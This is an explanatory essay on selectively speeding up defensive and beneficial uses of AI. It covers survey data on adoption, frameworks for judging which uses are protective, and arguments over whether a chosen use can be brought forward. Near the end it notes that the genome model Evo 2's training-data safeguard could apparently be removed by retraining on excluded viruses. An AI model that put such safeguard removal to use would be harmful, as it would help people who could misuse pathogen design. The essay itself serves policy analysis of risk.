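# Speeding up defensive and beneficial uses of AI while other uses lag

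## What it means to speed up some uses of AI and not others

Years can pass between when a machine can first do something and when people commonly use it for that. This delay is the diffusion lag. With AI, it creates a stock of latent capability, which is everything existing AI systems could do but that people don't yet use them for. Some of these capabilities would protect people, such as finding security holes in a hospital's software or flagging an outbreak a week earlier. Others would hurt people, and many could do either, depending on who uses them.

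Selective diffusion is the proposal to speed up the adoption of AI for chosen uses, or by chosen users, while other adoption stays slow or restricted. The usual candidates are cyber defence, biosecurity, alignment research (work on getting AI systems to pursue what their developers intend) and governments' ability to do their jobs. The proposal responds to a worry that, without intervention, some harmful uses could arrive before the protections against them. A hospital may need a budget line, a tender and a lawyer's approval before it can use a new tool, while an extortion gang needs none of these. That outcome isn't inevitable, since large defenders have more money and staff than most gangs.

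### From a capable model to changed work

Diffusion has at least four steps, and a programme that fixes one of them can leave the others unchanged. Suppose a model finds flaws in software when tested, so the capability exists. A company then builds a product around the model so that customers can check their own code without hiring machine-learning engineers. A water utility adopts the product by buying it. The water supply becomes safer only if the utility then changes its work, so that somebody reads the reports every week, checks which flaws are real, and schedules the downtime to install the fixes.

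Many organisations adopt AI without fully integrating it into their work. In August 2026 Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 graduates of its training programme for small-business owners. *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (Tribune, 2026) reported that 86% of them used AI, but only 18% of those users had fully integrated it into their core operations. These graduates are not typical small-business owners, so the 86% is a poor guide to small firms in general. The gap between use and full integration is more informative, because both figures come from the same group.

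Larger surveys found similar results. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Of their firms, 69% used AI, and the executives used it for an average of an hour and a half a week. Nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years, partly because firms that adopted AI recently have had little time to see one. According to IT Brief UK, 86% of small and medium-sized British firms that use AI told researchers from the British Chambers of Commerce and the University of Essex that job roles had not changed.

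The city government of Louisville has tried to address this last step. According to Route Fifty's *AI is already on the job, and Census is keeping count* (2026), the city looks for employees who are already interested, gives them tools and training, and has them find uses in their own departments and build the tools into the work there. It does not expect a central AI team to discover every use. This work is slow and specific to each department, and buying more licences would not replace it.

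### How far use trails capability

The best regular measure of AI adoption is a US Census Bureau survey, published every two weeks, that asks employers whether they used AI in the past two weeks. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a tabulation of the series by the consultancy Kent Applied, puts the share of businesses using AI at 17.3% in mid-November 2025, 21.8% in late July 2026 and 24.6% at the start of October 2026, a rise of about two-thirds of a percentage point a month.

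The Bureau measures use and not capability, so these figures alone can't establish a lag, but the availability and price of writing tools help to show one. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026), a study of the same survey by Census Bureau staff and academic economists, found that writing and editing are by far the most common task for which workers use generative AI. Nearly every business has writing to do, and chatbots that can help with it have been on sale for years. The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* (2026) reported that 73% of the owners who use AI in the Goldman Sachs survey either paid nothing or spent less than $100 a month. Yet only about a quarter of employers report any use of AI, and *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that 57% of adopters used it in three business functions or fewer.

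The other three-quarters may not all be lagging, though. The North Carolina Department of Commerce, in *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*, looked at why firms do not plan to adopt AI. The most common answer was that AI is "not applicable" to the business, and the next was not knowing what AI can do. A roofing contractor who gives the first answer may be right, or may not know what AI can do. The survey can't be used to distinguish these cases, so estimates of latent capability shouldn't assume that it can.

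The measured level of AI use also depends heavily on what counts as use. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked firms about AI "in producing goods or services", then switched to "any of its business functions". The programmer Simon Willison charted both versions in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026). Among firms with 250 or more employees, about 12% said yes under the old wording in September 2025, and about 30% did under the new wording by February 2026. Because the question changed, that jump can't be taken as growth. The later rise to about 40% by October 2026 doesn't have this problem, since the wording stayed the same. Weighting by employment also changes the figure. Bonney and colleagues calculated that 18% of firms used AI in the winter of 2025–26, but that those firms accounted for 32% of employment. About one business in ten responded to the supplementary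 questions behind that study.

The series had a second break in October 2026, when the Bureau, following a presidential order, replaced "Artificial Intelligence" in its question with "Super Intelligence". The share answering yes fell from 24.6% to 24.2%, and the share answering "do not know" rose from 9.6% to 13.9%. IBTimes UK, in *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*, noted that nobody has established that the new name caused the change.

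Firms in the series have been rather good at predicting their own uptake of AI. At the start of 2025, around 9% said they planned to use it within six months, and about that share were using it at the end of June (Federal Reserve, 2026). The following winter, 22% expected to be using it within six months, and 21.8% were using it in late July. Anyone who claims to have sped up a use of AI should therefore be able to show that adoption exceeded firms' forecasts, at least over six months.

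### Why some uses wait longer than others

Average adoption rates don't show the differences that matter when choosing which uses of AI to speed up. In early May 2026, 39.7% of firms in the information sector used AI, compared with about 14% in retail, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Bonney and colleagues found that firms use AI most in sales and marketing and least in production, distribution and sourcing. All firms can buy much the same tools, so most of these differences must come from the firms themselves and the work they do.

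Some uses of AI spread more slowly because they need better data. A marketing department can paste a draft into a chatbot, but a system that forecasts shortages needs records from several departments in one consistent form. An author at the American Enterprise Institute (AEI) who collected business surveys found that managers complain of fragmented, low-quality data and IT systems that do not connect, but warned that such surveys should be treated with caution. Skills also matter, and large firms have an advantage in them. Kommersant's *ИИ играет по-крупному* (2026) reports that 20.3% of all firms in OECD countries used AI in 2025, compared with 52.1% of large firms, and that the OECD attributes large firms' lead in advanced technologies to their money, technical capacity and trained staff. Routine is another cause. Kristina McElheran, who studies how firms adopt technology, told MIT Sloan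 that few people start a Monday free to redesign their work from scratch.

Liability and regulation are harder to weigh. Six in ten small American businesses worry about litigation and compliance costs from differing state laws on privacy and AI, according to a survey by the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, reported in Texas Border Business' *How Digital Innovation Is Reshaping U.S. Small Businesses* (2026). In the same survey, 66% of small firms already used AI, so the worry evidently doesn't stop most of them from using it. It probably matters more where a mistake can injure someone. Public agencies also have to go through procurement, with tenders and security reviews that private firms can skip.

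Physical trials also slow some uses down. An AI system may propose a drug candidate in an afternoon, but testers must still make it, give it to people and wait to see the effects. Money can shorten a tender or clean up a database, but it can't do much about the time a body takes to mount an immune response. Some of these delays are useful, because the trials that delay good vaccines also catch bad ones. Procurement, liability and physical testing all slow several of the uses that the proposal's advocates most want to speed up.

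The political scientist Jeffrey Ding distinguishes a country's innovation capacity, its ability to produce new breakthroughs, from its diffusion capacity, its ability to spread and adopt innovations across the economy (Ding, 2023). In *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, his testimony to the US Senate's intelligence committee, he sorted the indicators in the 2020 Global Innovation Index into these two groups to show that the capacities can diverge. China's average world rank was 13.8 on innovation and 47.2 on diffusion, while the American averages were 11.9 and 26.9. Ding calls China's pattern a "diffusion deficit" and thinks that analysts misjudged the Soviet Union by overlooking the same pattern there.

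Ding's argument is mainly about long-run economic growth, and he said it applies less to other ways AI affects national security. But he extended one point to armed forces, which can be first to field a system and still be far from adopting it throughout the ranks. Defenders of computer networks are in a similar position. His remedies (community colleges, field services that help small businesses adopt AI) would raise uptake of AI in general. Selective diffusion means speeding up some uses and not others, and it isn't obvious that the same measures can do that.

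### Bostrom's proposal about order

The idea of choosing the order in which technologies are developed predates current AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set it out in *Existential Risks* (2002), a paper on threats to humanity's survival. He argued that if a technology is feasible and profitable, somebody will probably develop it, and no ban will prevent this completely. An imperfect ban may be good enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, but a single breach of a ban on self-replicating machines that can live in the wild could end humanity. Bostrom argued that people can still influence the rate at which technologies arrive and perhaps their sequence. He called the resulting policy differential technological development, which means slowing the implementation of dangerous technologies and speeding up that of helpful ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies.

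He wrote of "implementation", so the policy covers deployment as well as invention, despite its name. In his nanotechnology example, defence systems should be in place before many independent powers acquire offensive capabilities, because a technology that many hold is extremely hard to contain. In biotechnology, he wanted vaccines, drugs, protective gear and sensors early, and biological weapons as late as possible. This is the origin of what later debate calls a head start, the period when defenders have a capability that most attackers lack.

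In the paper, Bostrom counted developments that help attack and defence equally as neutral for security, unless countries "we identify as responsible" make them, in which case they are an advantage. This makes it important who gets a technology first, as well as which technology comes first. He also put superintelligence among the technologies to hurry, because he argued that humanity must face its dangers at some point anyway and that it would help with the other risks. One can accept the principle of developing protective technologies first without agreeing that superintelligence is one of them. Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues later developed the principle under the name differential technology development, and Vitalik Buterin's d/acc programme favours technologies that help defence over attack.

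### Speeding, slowing, and choosing who goes first

People who favour selective diffusion can mean quite different policies. One is to speed up good uses by paying for datasets, training staff or building missing interfaces. A charity or a single ministry can start on this without anyone's permission. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) emphasises this advantage, since delaying a harmful application more often requires consensus. But a good use might have come just as soon without help, so the benefit depends on counterfactual acceleration, meaning how much earlier the use arrives because of the intervention.

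Laws, refusals trained into models, and controls on equipment or materials can slow bad uses of AI. These measures can delay harm even when protective uses make no progress. But each affects only the people, models, or goods it covers, and a developer that publishes an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, can no longer restrict who uses it.

A developer can give some users access to a model before others without changing what the model can do. For instance, it might release the model to vetted network defenders in March and to the public in June. This approach suits dual-use tools, which can serve both protective and harmful ends. A program that finds software flaws, for example, can help owners fix them or attackers exploit them. The three-month head start helps only if defenders fix flaws in that time and attackers don't get an equivalent tool elsewhere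 in April.

### The two questions, and what could answer them

Speeding up some uses of AI and not others raises two separate questions, whether it can be done and whether doing it lowers risk. It can be done only if somebody can bring a chosen use forward by a margin that matters without bringing the harmful ones forward by as much. Even then, the danger may not fall. A government might get an AI tool that finds software flaws to every hospital in the country a year early and not reduce the danger at all, because the hospitals had no staff to install the fixes. It might even increase the danger if the programme funded advances that attackers then used.

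No single kind of evidence can settle both questions. Conceptual work can sort uses into protective and harmful and expose confusion in the sorting, but it can't show that anyone is able to act on the result. Strategic argument adds how rivals might respond, using assumptions about their motives that are often hard to check. Formal models make such assumptions explicit and show which of them drive the conclusion, though the conclusion is still a guess if the inputs are. Historical cases show real institutions attempting something similar, but there are few of them, and nobody can observe the same history without the policy. Controlled tests measure only the capability step, meaning what a system can do under set conditions. Programme records establish who received access or money and when, but the body running the programme usually wrote them and seldom knows what would have happened otherwise.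 Repair data, such as how many flaws maintainers fixed and how quickly, come nearer to measuring actual protection, though they don't show how many attacks failed. Surveys can measure adoption and sometimes changes in work, with the same problems of wording and response as the Census series. Market behaviour reveals what people with money at stake expect, but they are mostly betting on profits, which may move quite differently from safety.

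## How to judge whether an AI application is defensive or beneficial

Anyone who wants to speed up protective uses of AI first has to decide which uses count. *Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) takes climate policy as its model. Low-emission technologies reduce the harm from fossil fuels, so it helps to have them sooner. The paper argues that governments and funders could treat other risks in the same way, and it divides risk-reducing technologies into safety, defensive and substitute technologies.

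Sandberg's chapter *Differential Technology Development* distinguishes safety technologies from defensive ones. Safety technologies modify the risky technology itself. Examples are carbon capture at a power plant and permissive action links, the code locks on nuclear weapons. Defensive technologies reduce the damage without modifying what causes it. Sandberg's example is seat belts and airbags, which leave the basic car unchanged. Substitutes, such as solar power in place of coal, do the same job with less risk. With AI, training a model to refuse to help build weapons would be a safety technology, and software that repairs the security flaws hackers exploit would be a defensive one. A narrow tool that did the work of a riskier autonomous agent would be a substitute.

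These classes are good for generating ideas. According to the original abstract of *Differential technology development* (2022), the approach can still help late in the spread of a harmful technology, so the protective technology doesn't always have to come first. But a technology belongs to a class only in relation to a particular risk, and it may make a different risk worse. Belonging to a class also doesn't show that the technology works. Military resentment delayed the installation of permissive action links for years, and Sandberg notes that the codes may have been all zeros. Sandbrink and colleagues call their approach one lens for finding options, which then need a broader assessment.

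### Protection without deciding who is good

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, worried more about who does the protecting. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he complained that too many plans to save the world involve giving a small group extreme and opaque power and hoping that they use it wisely. He wanted technologies that make defence easier without "centralized choke points that impose their own definitions of who is good and bad". One of his examples is Switzerland, whose mountains have helped it stay independent while its cantons keep a great deal of power.

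Buterin's design rule in *d/acc* (2025) is that people should make tools that are naturally better at building and protecting than at destroying, so that safety doesn't depend on the right people being in charge. An air filter easily meets this standard because it removes viruses from a room no matter who turns it on, and a terrorist gains almost nothing by owning one.

The rule is stricter than Bostrom's, which welcomed technologies that help attack and defence equally if "responsible" countries developed them. Buterin objects that enthusiasm for American military technology means betting on the morals of every future American government. Gated access also does badly on his test, because the developer must decide who can use the model. He thinks that central authorities are often the source of the risk, and points out that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that Covid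 is airborne. His proposed emergency brake on AI would stop industrial AI chips from working unless several international bodies signed a permission every week. The permission would cover all the chips or none, which would make it hard to exempt a military.

The test still requires people to agree on what an attack is. Buterin separates cyber defence, where reasonable people can easily agree who the attacker is, from "info defence", where they often can't. For example, people agree that stealing a wallet is an attack, but they may disagree about whether a fact-checker is correcting falsehoods or censoring opinions. For these disputes he likes Community Notes, a Twitter system that shows corrections when users across the political spectrum approve of them. He admits that nobody can classify every technology cleanly, but says that words like "freedom" are also imprecise and still useful.

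### Why a label on the technology is not enough

Unclear cases may be more common than Buterin suggests. *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) reports that some well-informed people call brain-computer interfaces "obviously" defensive, because they might help humans keep up with AI. Others call them "obviously" offensive, because companies or governments might use them to dominate people.

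Much of the difficulty comes from dual use, which is a matter of degree. Nielsen's clearest examples of protective technology are flame-retardant building materials and safer aircraft, which have hardly any harmful use. A program that finds security flaws is at the other extreme. *Beyond Defensive Technology* raises the possibility of technologies that work only when used for defence. That would solve the problem, but few AI tools could meet the standard. A request to test a company's network can look much the same whether it comes from the company or from a thief.

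Even a tool with a clear purpose can have different effects in different circumstances. Vaccines are among the most defensive technologies, and Nielsen thinks they clearly reduce risk overall. But a group that withholds a vaccine from its enemies could use the disease as a weapon. He compares this to accounts of invaders who deliberately spread smallpox and relied on their own immunity.

Whether a tool favours defence also depends on how quickly each side adopts it. When a software company publishes a patch, attackers can study it to find the flaw it fixes, so the patch protects customers who install it quickly and may expose those who don't. Some defensive technologies are also easy to use for attack. A nuclear force built to retaliate may deter an attack, but Nielsen notes that its effect depends partly on how easily its owner could use it to strike first. Rivals may also see a defensive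 system as preparation for an attack, which was a common objection to American missile defence.

AI applications should be judged one deployment at a time, where a deployment is a particular tool used by particular people on particular terms. "AI for biosecurity" is too broad a category to approve or reject.

### Six questions to ask about a deployment

None of these authors gives a full checklist, but their arguments support six questions.

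1. How does the deployment change expected harm? The comparison is with what would have happened without it. Suppose that releasing a tool early prevents 100 break-ins, and that criminals use it for 30. If they would have carried out 25 of those 30 with some other tool, the release adds only five break-ins and the net gain is 95. If they had no alternative, the gain is 70.
2. How easy is it to misuse? A tool that an attacker can use as it stands is worse than one that he would have to rebuild.
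3. Does it speed up AI in general? Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) treats any such spillover as a cost to weigh against the benefit of having the application sooner, at least for people who think faster AI progress is dangerous.
4. Does it concentrate power? Bostrom listed surveillance among the technologies that reduce risk, because it makes rules easier to enforce. Nielsen expects that surveillance will increase risk by default, since so many people see it as an instrument of tyranny.
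5. Can people undo it? A company can switch off a hosted service, but it can't recall a file that thousands of people have copied.
6. Who bears the errors? Nielsen mentions proposals to cool the planet with particles in the stratosphere, which might disrupt the Indian monsoon. The people who chose to do this might not be the ones who lost their harvest.

Buterin prefers to deal with errors through legal liability. He would hold users liable first, since they decide what an AI system does, and then the companies that develop or deploy it, since users may be unable to pay. He also suggests making the owners of equipment liable if an AI system hijacks it to do catastrophic harm. This would give owners a reason to secure their equipment, but it would be hard on a small clinic that can't afford to do so.

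The answers to these questions have no common unit, so adding them up would give a false impression of precision. The questions are more useful for finding out what a disagreement is about.

### Four applications

The table rates four applications by reasoning from how each would work, and not from measurements.

| Question | Software flaw finder | DNA order screener | Negotiation assistant | Pathogen-design model for vaccines |
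|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on expected harm | Depends on how fast owners make repairs | Probably lower | Depends on who is negotiating | Uncertain, with a terrible worst case |
| Ease of misuse | High | Low | Moderate | High |
| Spillover to general AI | Some, through coding skill | Little | Little | Little |
| Concentration of power | Higher if gated | Moderate | Potentially severe | Higher if gated |
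| Reversibility | Mixed | Good | Poor if agreements are self-enforcing | Very poor if the model leaks |
| Who bears the errors | Maintainers and software users | Blocked researchers and the public | People outside the talks | Anyone an outbreak reaches |

A flaw finder reads a program and reports possible flaws that nobody has checked yet. The program's owner and an attacker want the same report, so misuse takes almost no extra work. That favours giving the tool only to vetted defenders. But its developer then chooses which hospitals and countries to protect, and a small volunteer project may never get access. Opening the tool to everyone takes that choice away from the developer, but it also equips attackers. Which policy does more harm depends largely on how quickly owners fix the flaws they find.

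Formal verification, which Buterin is enthusiastic about, can reduce this conflict. It uses mathematical proof to check that a program behaves as its specification requires. A proof that a program lacks a certain kind of flaw is valuable to the program's users but of very little use to an attacker. A funder who cares about both misuse and concentration of power therefore has a reason to prefer tools that prove the absence of flaws over tools that find flaws, though proofs cover only what somebody has thought to specify. Tools that find flaws also make a different kind of error, false alarms, which take up the time of maintainers who may never have asked for the reports.

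The DNA order screener checks orders placed with companies that make DNA. Buterin noted in 2023 that someone could design a genetic sequence, send it to a lab and receive the result within five days. In Sandberg's terms, a screener is a safety technology, because it changes the ordering service itself. Sandberg wants screening to go beyond comparing orders with a list of known pathogens. A supplier's screener doesn't cover benchtop machines, which make DNA in the buyer's own lab, and he warns that these will need new safeguards.

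The screener does badly on Buterin's test because it is a choke point by design, and somebody has to decide which sequences are too dangerous to sell. Publishing everything about it would also help a malicious buyer find out what it misses. Yet it does well on most of the other questions. The gatekeeper's power is narrow, a customer can appeal against a refusal, and the operator can correct a bad rule the next day. This is a good reason not to rule out an application just because it is centralised, since how much power a gatekeeper has and whether anybody can challenge its decisions matter more than whether there is one.

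The negotiation assistant looks better at first. Forethought argues that negotiators often miss deals that all parties would prefer, especially when time is short, many parties are involved, or they can't share information openly. An AI system could search far more possible deals, and could process each side's secrets without revealing them to the others. Forethought also considers such tools peripheral to core AI progress, so they should have little effect on its speed. If they helped rival states or companies agree to slow down a dangerous race, the benefit could be enormous.

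But Forethought also warns that some coordination tools could help small cliques gain power and keep it at everyone else's expense. Conspirators find it hard to trust each other, which gives the rest of society some protection. A tool that let a dozen officers secretly agree on how to divide up a government, and guaranteed that none could back out, would remove that protection. Forethought adds that tools for making commitments could start a race to extort opponents with credible threats, and could lock humanity into choices before it is wise enough to make them.

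The application that does well on spillover may be the worst of the four for concentration of power. Most of the danger comes from binding commitments, secrecy and unequal access rather than from the search for a good deal. An assistant that suggests terms and leaves people free to refuse them is easier to justify than one that also enforces the agreement. It would still favor whoever had the better version, and the agreement would still affect people who had no part in negotiating it.

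The conflict between purpose and capability is most serious for pathogen-design models. Vaccine developers could use one to predict how a virus might change and prepare for strains that don't exist yet, but an attacker could use the same predictions to choose a strain. Because vaccine developers have to wait for trials and attackers don't, a model that helps both equally in the laboratory could still give attackers an advantage outside it.

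Misuse, reversibility and the burden of errors all favour tight restrictions here. Concentration of power counts against them, and Buterin wants open-source vaccines that people can verify and manufacture locally. These aims are partly compatible, since a laboratory could publish a vaccine's recipe without publishing the model used to develop it. Outsiders could then test the vaccine, though they would still rely on the laboratory for new vaccines.

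Safer substitutes may be better still. For research that makes pathogens more dangerous in order to study them, Sandberg suggests pushing for universal vaccines against the whole class of pathogen, along with proper containment. He applies the same thinking to proposed self-spreading vaccines for wild animals, which use a live virus. A non-viral delivery method could achieve the same end with less risk. A funder could likewise favour models that can design vaccine components but not a complete virus, if developers can separate those abilities.

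### Whether anyone can judge this in advance

Critics can object that these judgments require foresight that nobody has. Sandberg supports the approach but gives examples of people failing to foresee what a technology would do. When someone asked Hiram Maxim, the inventor of the machine gun, whether it would make war more terrible, he replied that it would make war impossible. In the 1960s, Pyotr Ufimtsev worked out how to design surfaces that don't reflect radar. Soviet military censors saw no reason to keep his work secret, and American engineers later used a translation of it in their stealth bomber project.

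Opinions about what is protective also change over time. Nielsen suspects that few people today would share Bostrom's view of superintelligence as protective. He wonders how much such views depend on the worries of the time, which in 2002 were more about nanotechnology than AI. He admits that it is tempting to give up on long-range foresight and respond only to imminent problems.

Sandberg replies that unreliable foresight is better than none, and that effects are easier to foresee when the danger comes from a technology's defining feature, when the technology improves in small steps, or when it spreads slowly enough for people to watch what happens. Indirect effects are harder to foresee. By these standards, the risk from a pathogen-design model is fairly easy to foresee. A DNA screener acts directly on a specific problem, so its benefit is also fairly predictable. A negotiation assistant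 affects the world through politics, so confident forecasts about it deserve much less trust.

A variety of funders and protective tools can make up for some bad judgements. Sandberg argues that a good idea needs only one funder to recognise it to get started. If ten funders judge independently and each has a 20% chance of seeing a project's value, the chance that at least one backs it is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. A wide range of protective tools also means a single failure matters less.

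The same arithmetic applies to mistakes, a problem that Sandberg and others call the unilateralist's curse. If 20 groups each have a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that a harmful tool is safe to release, the chance that at least one releases it is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Both calculations generously assume that decisions are independent. If funders all follow the same fashions, as Nielsen's nanotechnology example suggests, ten of them may protect against error little better than one.

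Nielsen recommends regular reassessment by diverse, independent evaluators, and wonders whether prediction markets could help. Reassessment would catch some mistakes, but that helps only if somebody can act on the findings. A funder can stop paying for a screener that blocks too many legitimate orders, and a developer can withdraw a hosted flaw finder that criminals have learned to use, but nobody can withdraw a pathogen-design model after its weights are public. Portfolios and review can justify taking chances on tools whose failures are limited and reversible, while a tool that could do irreversible harm needs a much stronger case before release.

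## Arguments about whether a chosen use can be brought forward

Funding a well-chosen protective application achieves nothing if the application would have arrived just as soon without the money. Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt, in an essay on AI tools written for the research organisation Forethought, argue that funders can often bring an application forward. They find it hard to imagine doing so by decades, since markets tend to supply valuable tools fairly soon after they become possible. But money and talent are still flowing into AI, which suggests that investors haven't yet taken all the good opportunities. They think the gain may be only a few weeks or months for profitable or fashionable applications, but could be many months or even years for applications that are hard to envision or that few people have an incentive to build.

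### Four levers

One way to bring a chosen use forward is to collect training data for it. Models get better at a job by training on examples of it, and good examples of many protective jobs are scarce. To build an assistant that helps officials avoid serious mistakes, someone could collect a dataset of mistakes that people have already identified. Automatic scoring also helps, because it lets a model practise without human help. DeepMind's AlphaGo improved by playing Go against itself, and every game had a clear winner. Negotiations don't have a clear winner, so Forethought suggests investing in benchmarks that measure how well a negotiation tool performs. Training for a benchmark can also improve a model's other skills, so a narrow benchmark is better than a broad one for speeding up a chosen use while others lag.

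Developers can also bring a use forward with scaffolding, the software around a model that organises its work, and with extra training after the main run. A scaffold for a forecasting tool might make the model look up how often similar events have happened, read this week's news and then list reasons its first estimate could be wrong. The next model may do this without a scaffold. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt accept that, but think the work can still be worthwhile if the boost comes at a critical time or if the tool produces data that later systems can learn from.

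The third is compute, the processing power that AI runs on. As AI systems take over more research, progress on a problem will depend increasingly on how much compute it gets. A company could then speed up alignment research by reassigning part of a data centre, instead of spending years recruiting and training people. This would give a few executives and officials a lot of influence over which work AI does first, so the essay recommends winning their support in advance.

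The last way to bring a use forward is to work on the things besides AI that affect whether people adopt a tool. A health agency might ignore an excellent outbreak detector because the screens are confusing, nobody has heard of the vendor, or the agency can't send patient records to an outside server. A better interface, a trusted brand and good privacy technology would fix these problems, and so would preparing the agency's staff before the tool is ready.

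The right lever depends on what is holding the application back. More data won't help the outbreak detector if the agency's lawyers are the obstacle. Some levers are also easier to use without permission. Anyone can publish a dataset or write a scaffold, but reassigning a company's compute is up to its leaders, and preparing a health agency requires the agency's cooperation.

### Why a few months could be enough

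Forethought argues that small gains in time matter more when AI is progressing quickly, because a few months can separate systems with very different abilities. A small gain could also mean that a remedy arrives before the risk it addresses instead of after it.

Suppose, using invented dates, that on 1 July 2027 somebody publishes a model that lets amateurs break into the controllers that run water-treatment plants. If this were left to the market, most water utilities would have a repair tool for those controllers working by 1 October, so they would be exposed for three months. If a charity instead started paying for test data and staff training in January 2027, the utilities would be ready on 1 May, two months before the model's release.

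The charity doesn't know when the attack model will arrive, though, and the result depends on that date.

| Attack model arrives | Without the programme | With the programme |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | 7 months exposed | 2 months exposed |
| 1 July 2027 | 3 months exposed | Ready 2 months early |
| 1 December 2027 | Ready 2 months early | Ready 7 months early |

The order reverses only if the attack model arrives in the five months between 1 May and 1 October. If it were equally likely to arrive at any time in 2027 or 2028, the chance would be 5/24, or about 21%. With a one-month speed-up, it would be about 4%.

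If the attack model arrives in March, the programme still cuts the period of exposure by five months, from seven to two. How much this is worth depends on the kind of harm. If criminals attack a few plants every month, each month saved prevents some attacks. If the first attack could be an irreversible catastrophe, being two months late may be almost as bad as being seven months late, and having the defence ready before the attack model matters far more.

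The programme might also help the attackers. If its test data let somebody finish the attack model three months sooner, on 1 April, utilities would still be exposed for a month, even though the defence would be ready five months sooner. The programme's benefit therefore depends on how much more it speeds up the defence than the attack.

### Whether it would have happened anyway

Bostrom argued that people may still influence when a technology is developed, even if somebody will eventually develop every feasible one. Forethought's appendices address harder objections. Companies may already have taken the best opportunities. If they haven't, a charity's spending may lead them to spend less, so that the application is soon no further along than it would have been. Later automation could also make the work easy to repeat. A future AI system might need only an afternoon to assemble a dataset that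 took a hundred people a year. New models may also make the work useless, as deep learning did to earlier machine-translation tools.

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt concede that large and lasting boosts will be hard to achieve. They reply that these effects can be slow. If the market takes a year or two to adjust, the application is ahead of schedule during that time, and this may be when it matters. Their argument implies that a speed-up is worth paying for under these conditions:

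- The market would have left the gap open for long enough to matter.
- The gain either falls at a crucial time or compounds, for example by producing data that improves the next version.
- The work still fits the models that people are using by then. This favours short-term projects, and general datasets over scaffolds built for one model.
- AI can't soon do the same work cheaply. Work that needs human input, or experiments that run at the speed of biology, is safer in this respect.

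Starting early is particularly useful in the last case. If a safety trial must take eight months, a team that starts it a year sooner finishes a year sooner, however capable AI becomes.

Nielsen argues in his 2024 notes that markets supply safety well when customers bear an obvious and immediate risk. After early Comet jets crashed, for example, other manufacturers quickly learned to build safer aircraft. Markets do worse when the harm falls on third parties, takes decades to appear or is hard to measure. By this reasoning, a charity can do more to speed up outbreak detection for a whole region than security software that banks will buy anyway.

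But a use that the market neglects often has no obvious buyer. A charity could build a tool for verifying arms treaties years early and then find that no government has a budget for it. So where the possible speed-up is largest, the charity may have to keep funding adoption after it has funded development.

Nielsen (2026) argues in *Which Future?* that nearly all technical alignment work also serves AI companies' business goals, because customers want systems that do what they ask. If he is right, outside funders should avoid work that companies would pay for anyway and look for safety problems that don't affect sales.

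### Spreading defences widely

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, also want defenders to adopt AI faster, but they object to keeping powerful AI in a few hands. They argue in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that policy should centre on resilience, the capacity of a system to deal with harm. The measures they propose include early-warning systems, more technical expertise in government, incentives for defenders to adopt AI, and making AI widely available for defence. In his slides for a talk on the essay, Narayanan summarises the advice as "Improve resilience, promote diffusion."

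Narayanan and Kapoor oppose nonproliferation policies, which limit how many people can obtain powerful AI. Knowledge of how to build capable models is already widespread and costs keep falling, so they expect enforcement would have to become ever more draconian. They also think these policies make society more fragile. If many applications rely on one model, a flaw in that model exposes all of them, much as worms in the 2000s could spread widely because so many computers ran Windows. And if the model leaks, a society that relied on keeping it restricted may have no other defence ready.

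The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) puts the gap between the best models and publicly available ones at a few months at most. It accepts that restricting access might help in the short run, but argues that the urgent job is to prepare for when everyone has the capability. It calls for AI-assisted security testing for schools, hospitals, small businesses and power grids, and describes industry efforts such as Project Glasswing and OpenAI's cybersecurity grants as important but insufficient.

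Kapoor and Narayanan's main historical evidence is about fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of unusual inputs to see what breaks it. Fuzzers have long found flaws on a scale that people can't match, and anyone can download one. Yet they became core defensive tools, largely because organisations that work on defence paid for them and because defenders have deeper access to the systems they test. This is good evidence that free availability doesn't have to favour attackers, but it is less reassuring for a hospital that can't afford to hire someone to run a fuzzer. Kapoor and Narayanan also recall that the early internet completely upset the balance between attackers and defenders for a while, when 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites.

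The two essays largely agree about non-AI barriers. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to pay for training and open data, and to remove legal uncertainty. They say a 2000 US law that made electronic signatures valid was instrumental in promoting online commerce. They also credit clear federal rules in 2016 with a rapid rise in registered drones and certified pilots. These examples support the idea that a government can bring forward a particular use, since neither measure sped up technology in general. But nobody observed the same industries without the measures, so the examples don't show how much time the measures saved.

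The disagreement is mainly about who should have the tools, and it comes partly from different expectations about AI. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that open models and wide availability could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They recommend both cautiously and want governments to be ready to change course. Resilience is also politically difficult because it needs legislators, agencies and local institutions to work together, which Narayanan and Kapoor think the United States does badly. They suspect that restricting a few AI companies looks attractive partly because the executive branch can do it alone.

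### Whether the good uses can be separated

Nielsen doubts that anyone can speed up only the protective uses of the most powerful technologies, because he thinks a deep enough understanding of the world is inherently dual use. To make a virus that delivers a gene therapy, biologists must learn to control how it evades the immune system. Someone designing a pandemic would want the same knowledge.

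Nielsen's example is Evo 2, the Arc Institute's model of genomes. Its training data excludes viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants, and the model is very bad at generating viruses that infect humans. But its developers released the model and its training code, and Nielsen is nearly certain that people could quickly remove the safeguard by training the model on the missing viruses. Companies would have a commercial reason to do so, since gene therapies need viruses that can infect human cells.

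This argument is strongest against measures that teach a model more about a dangerous subject, and much weaker against measures that remove other barriers to adoption. For example, a dataset of human viruses could help a weapon designer, but a clearer screen on a hospital's outbreak detector would not.

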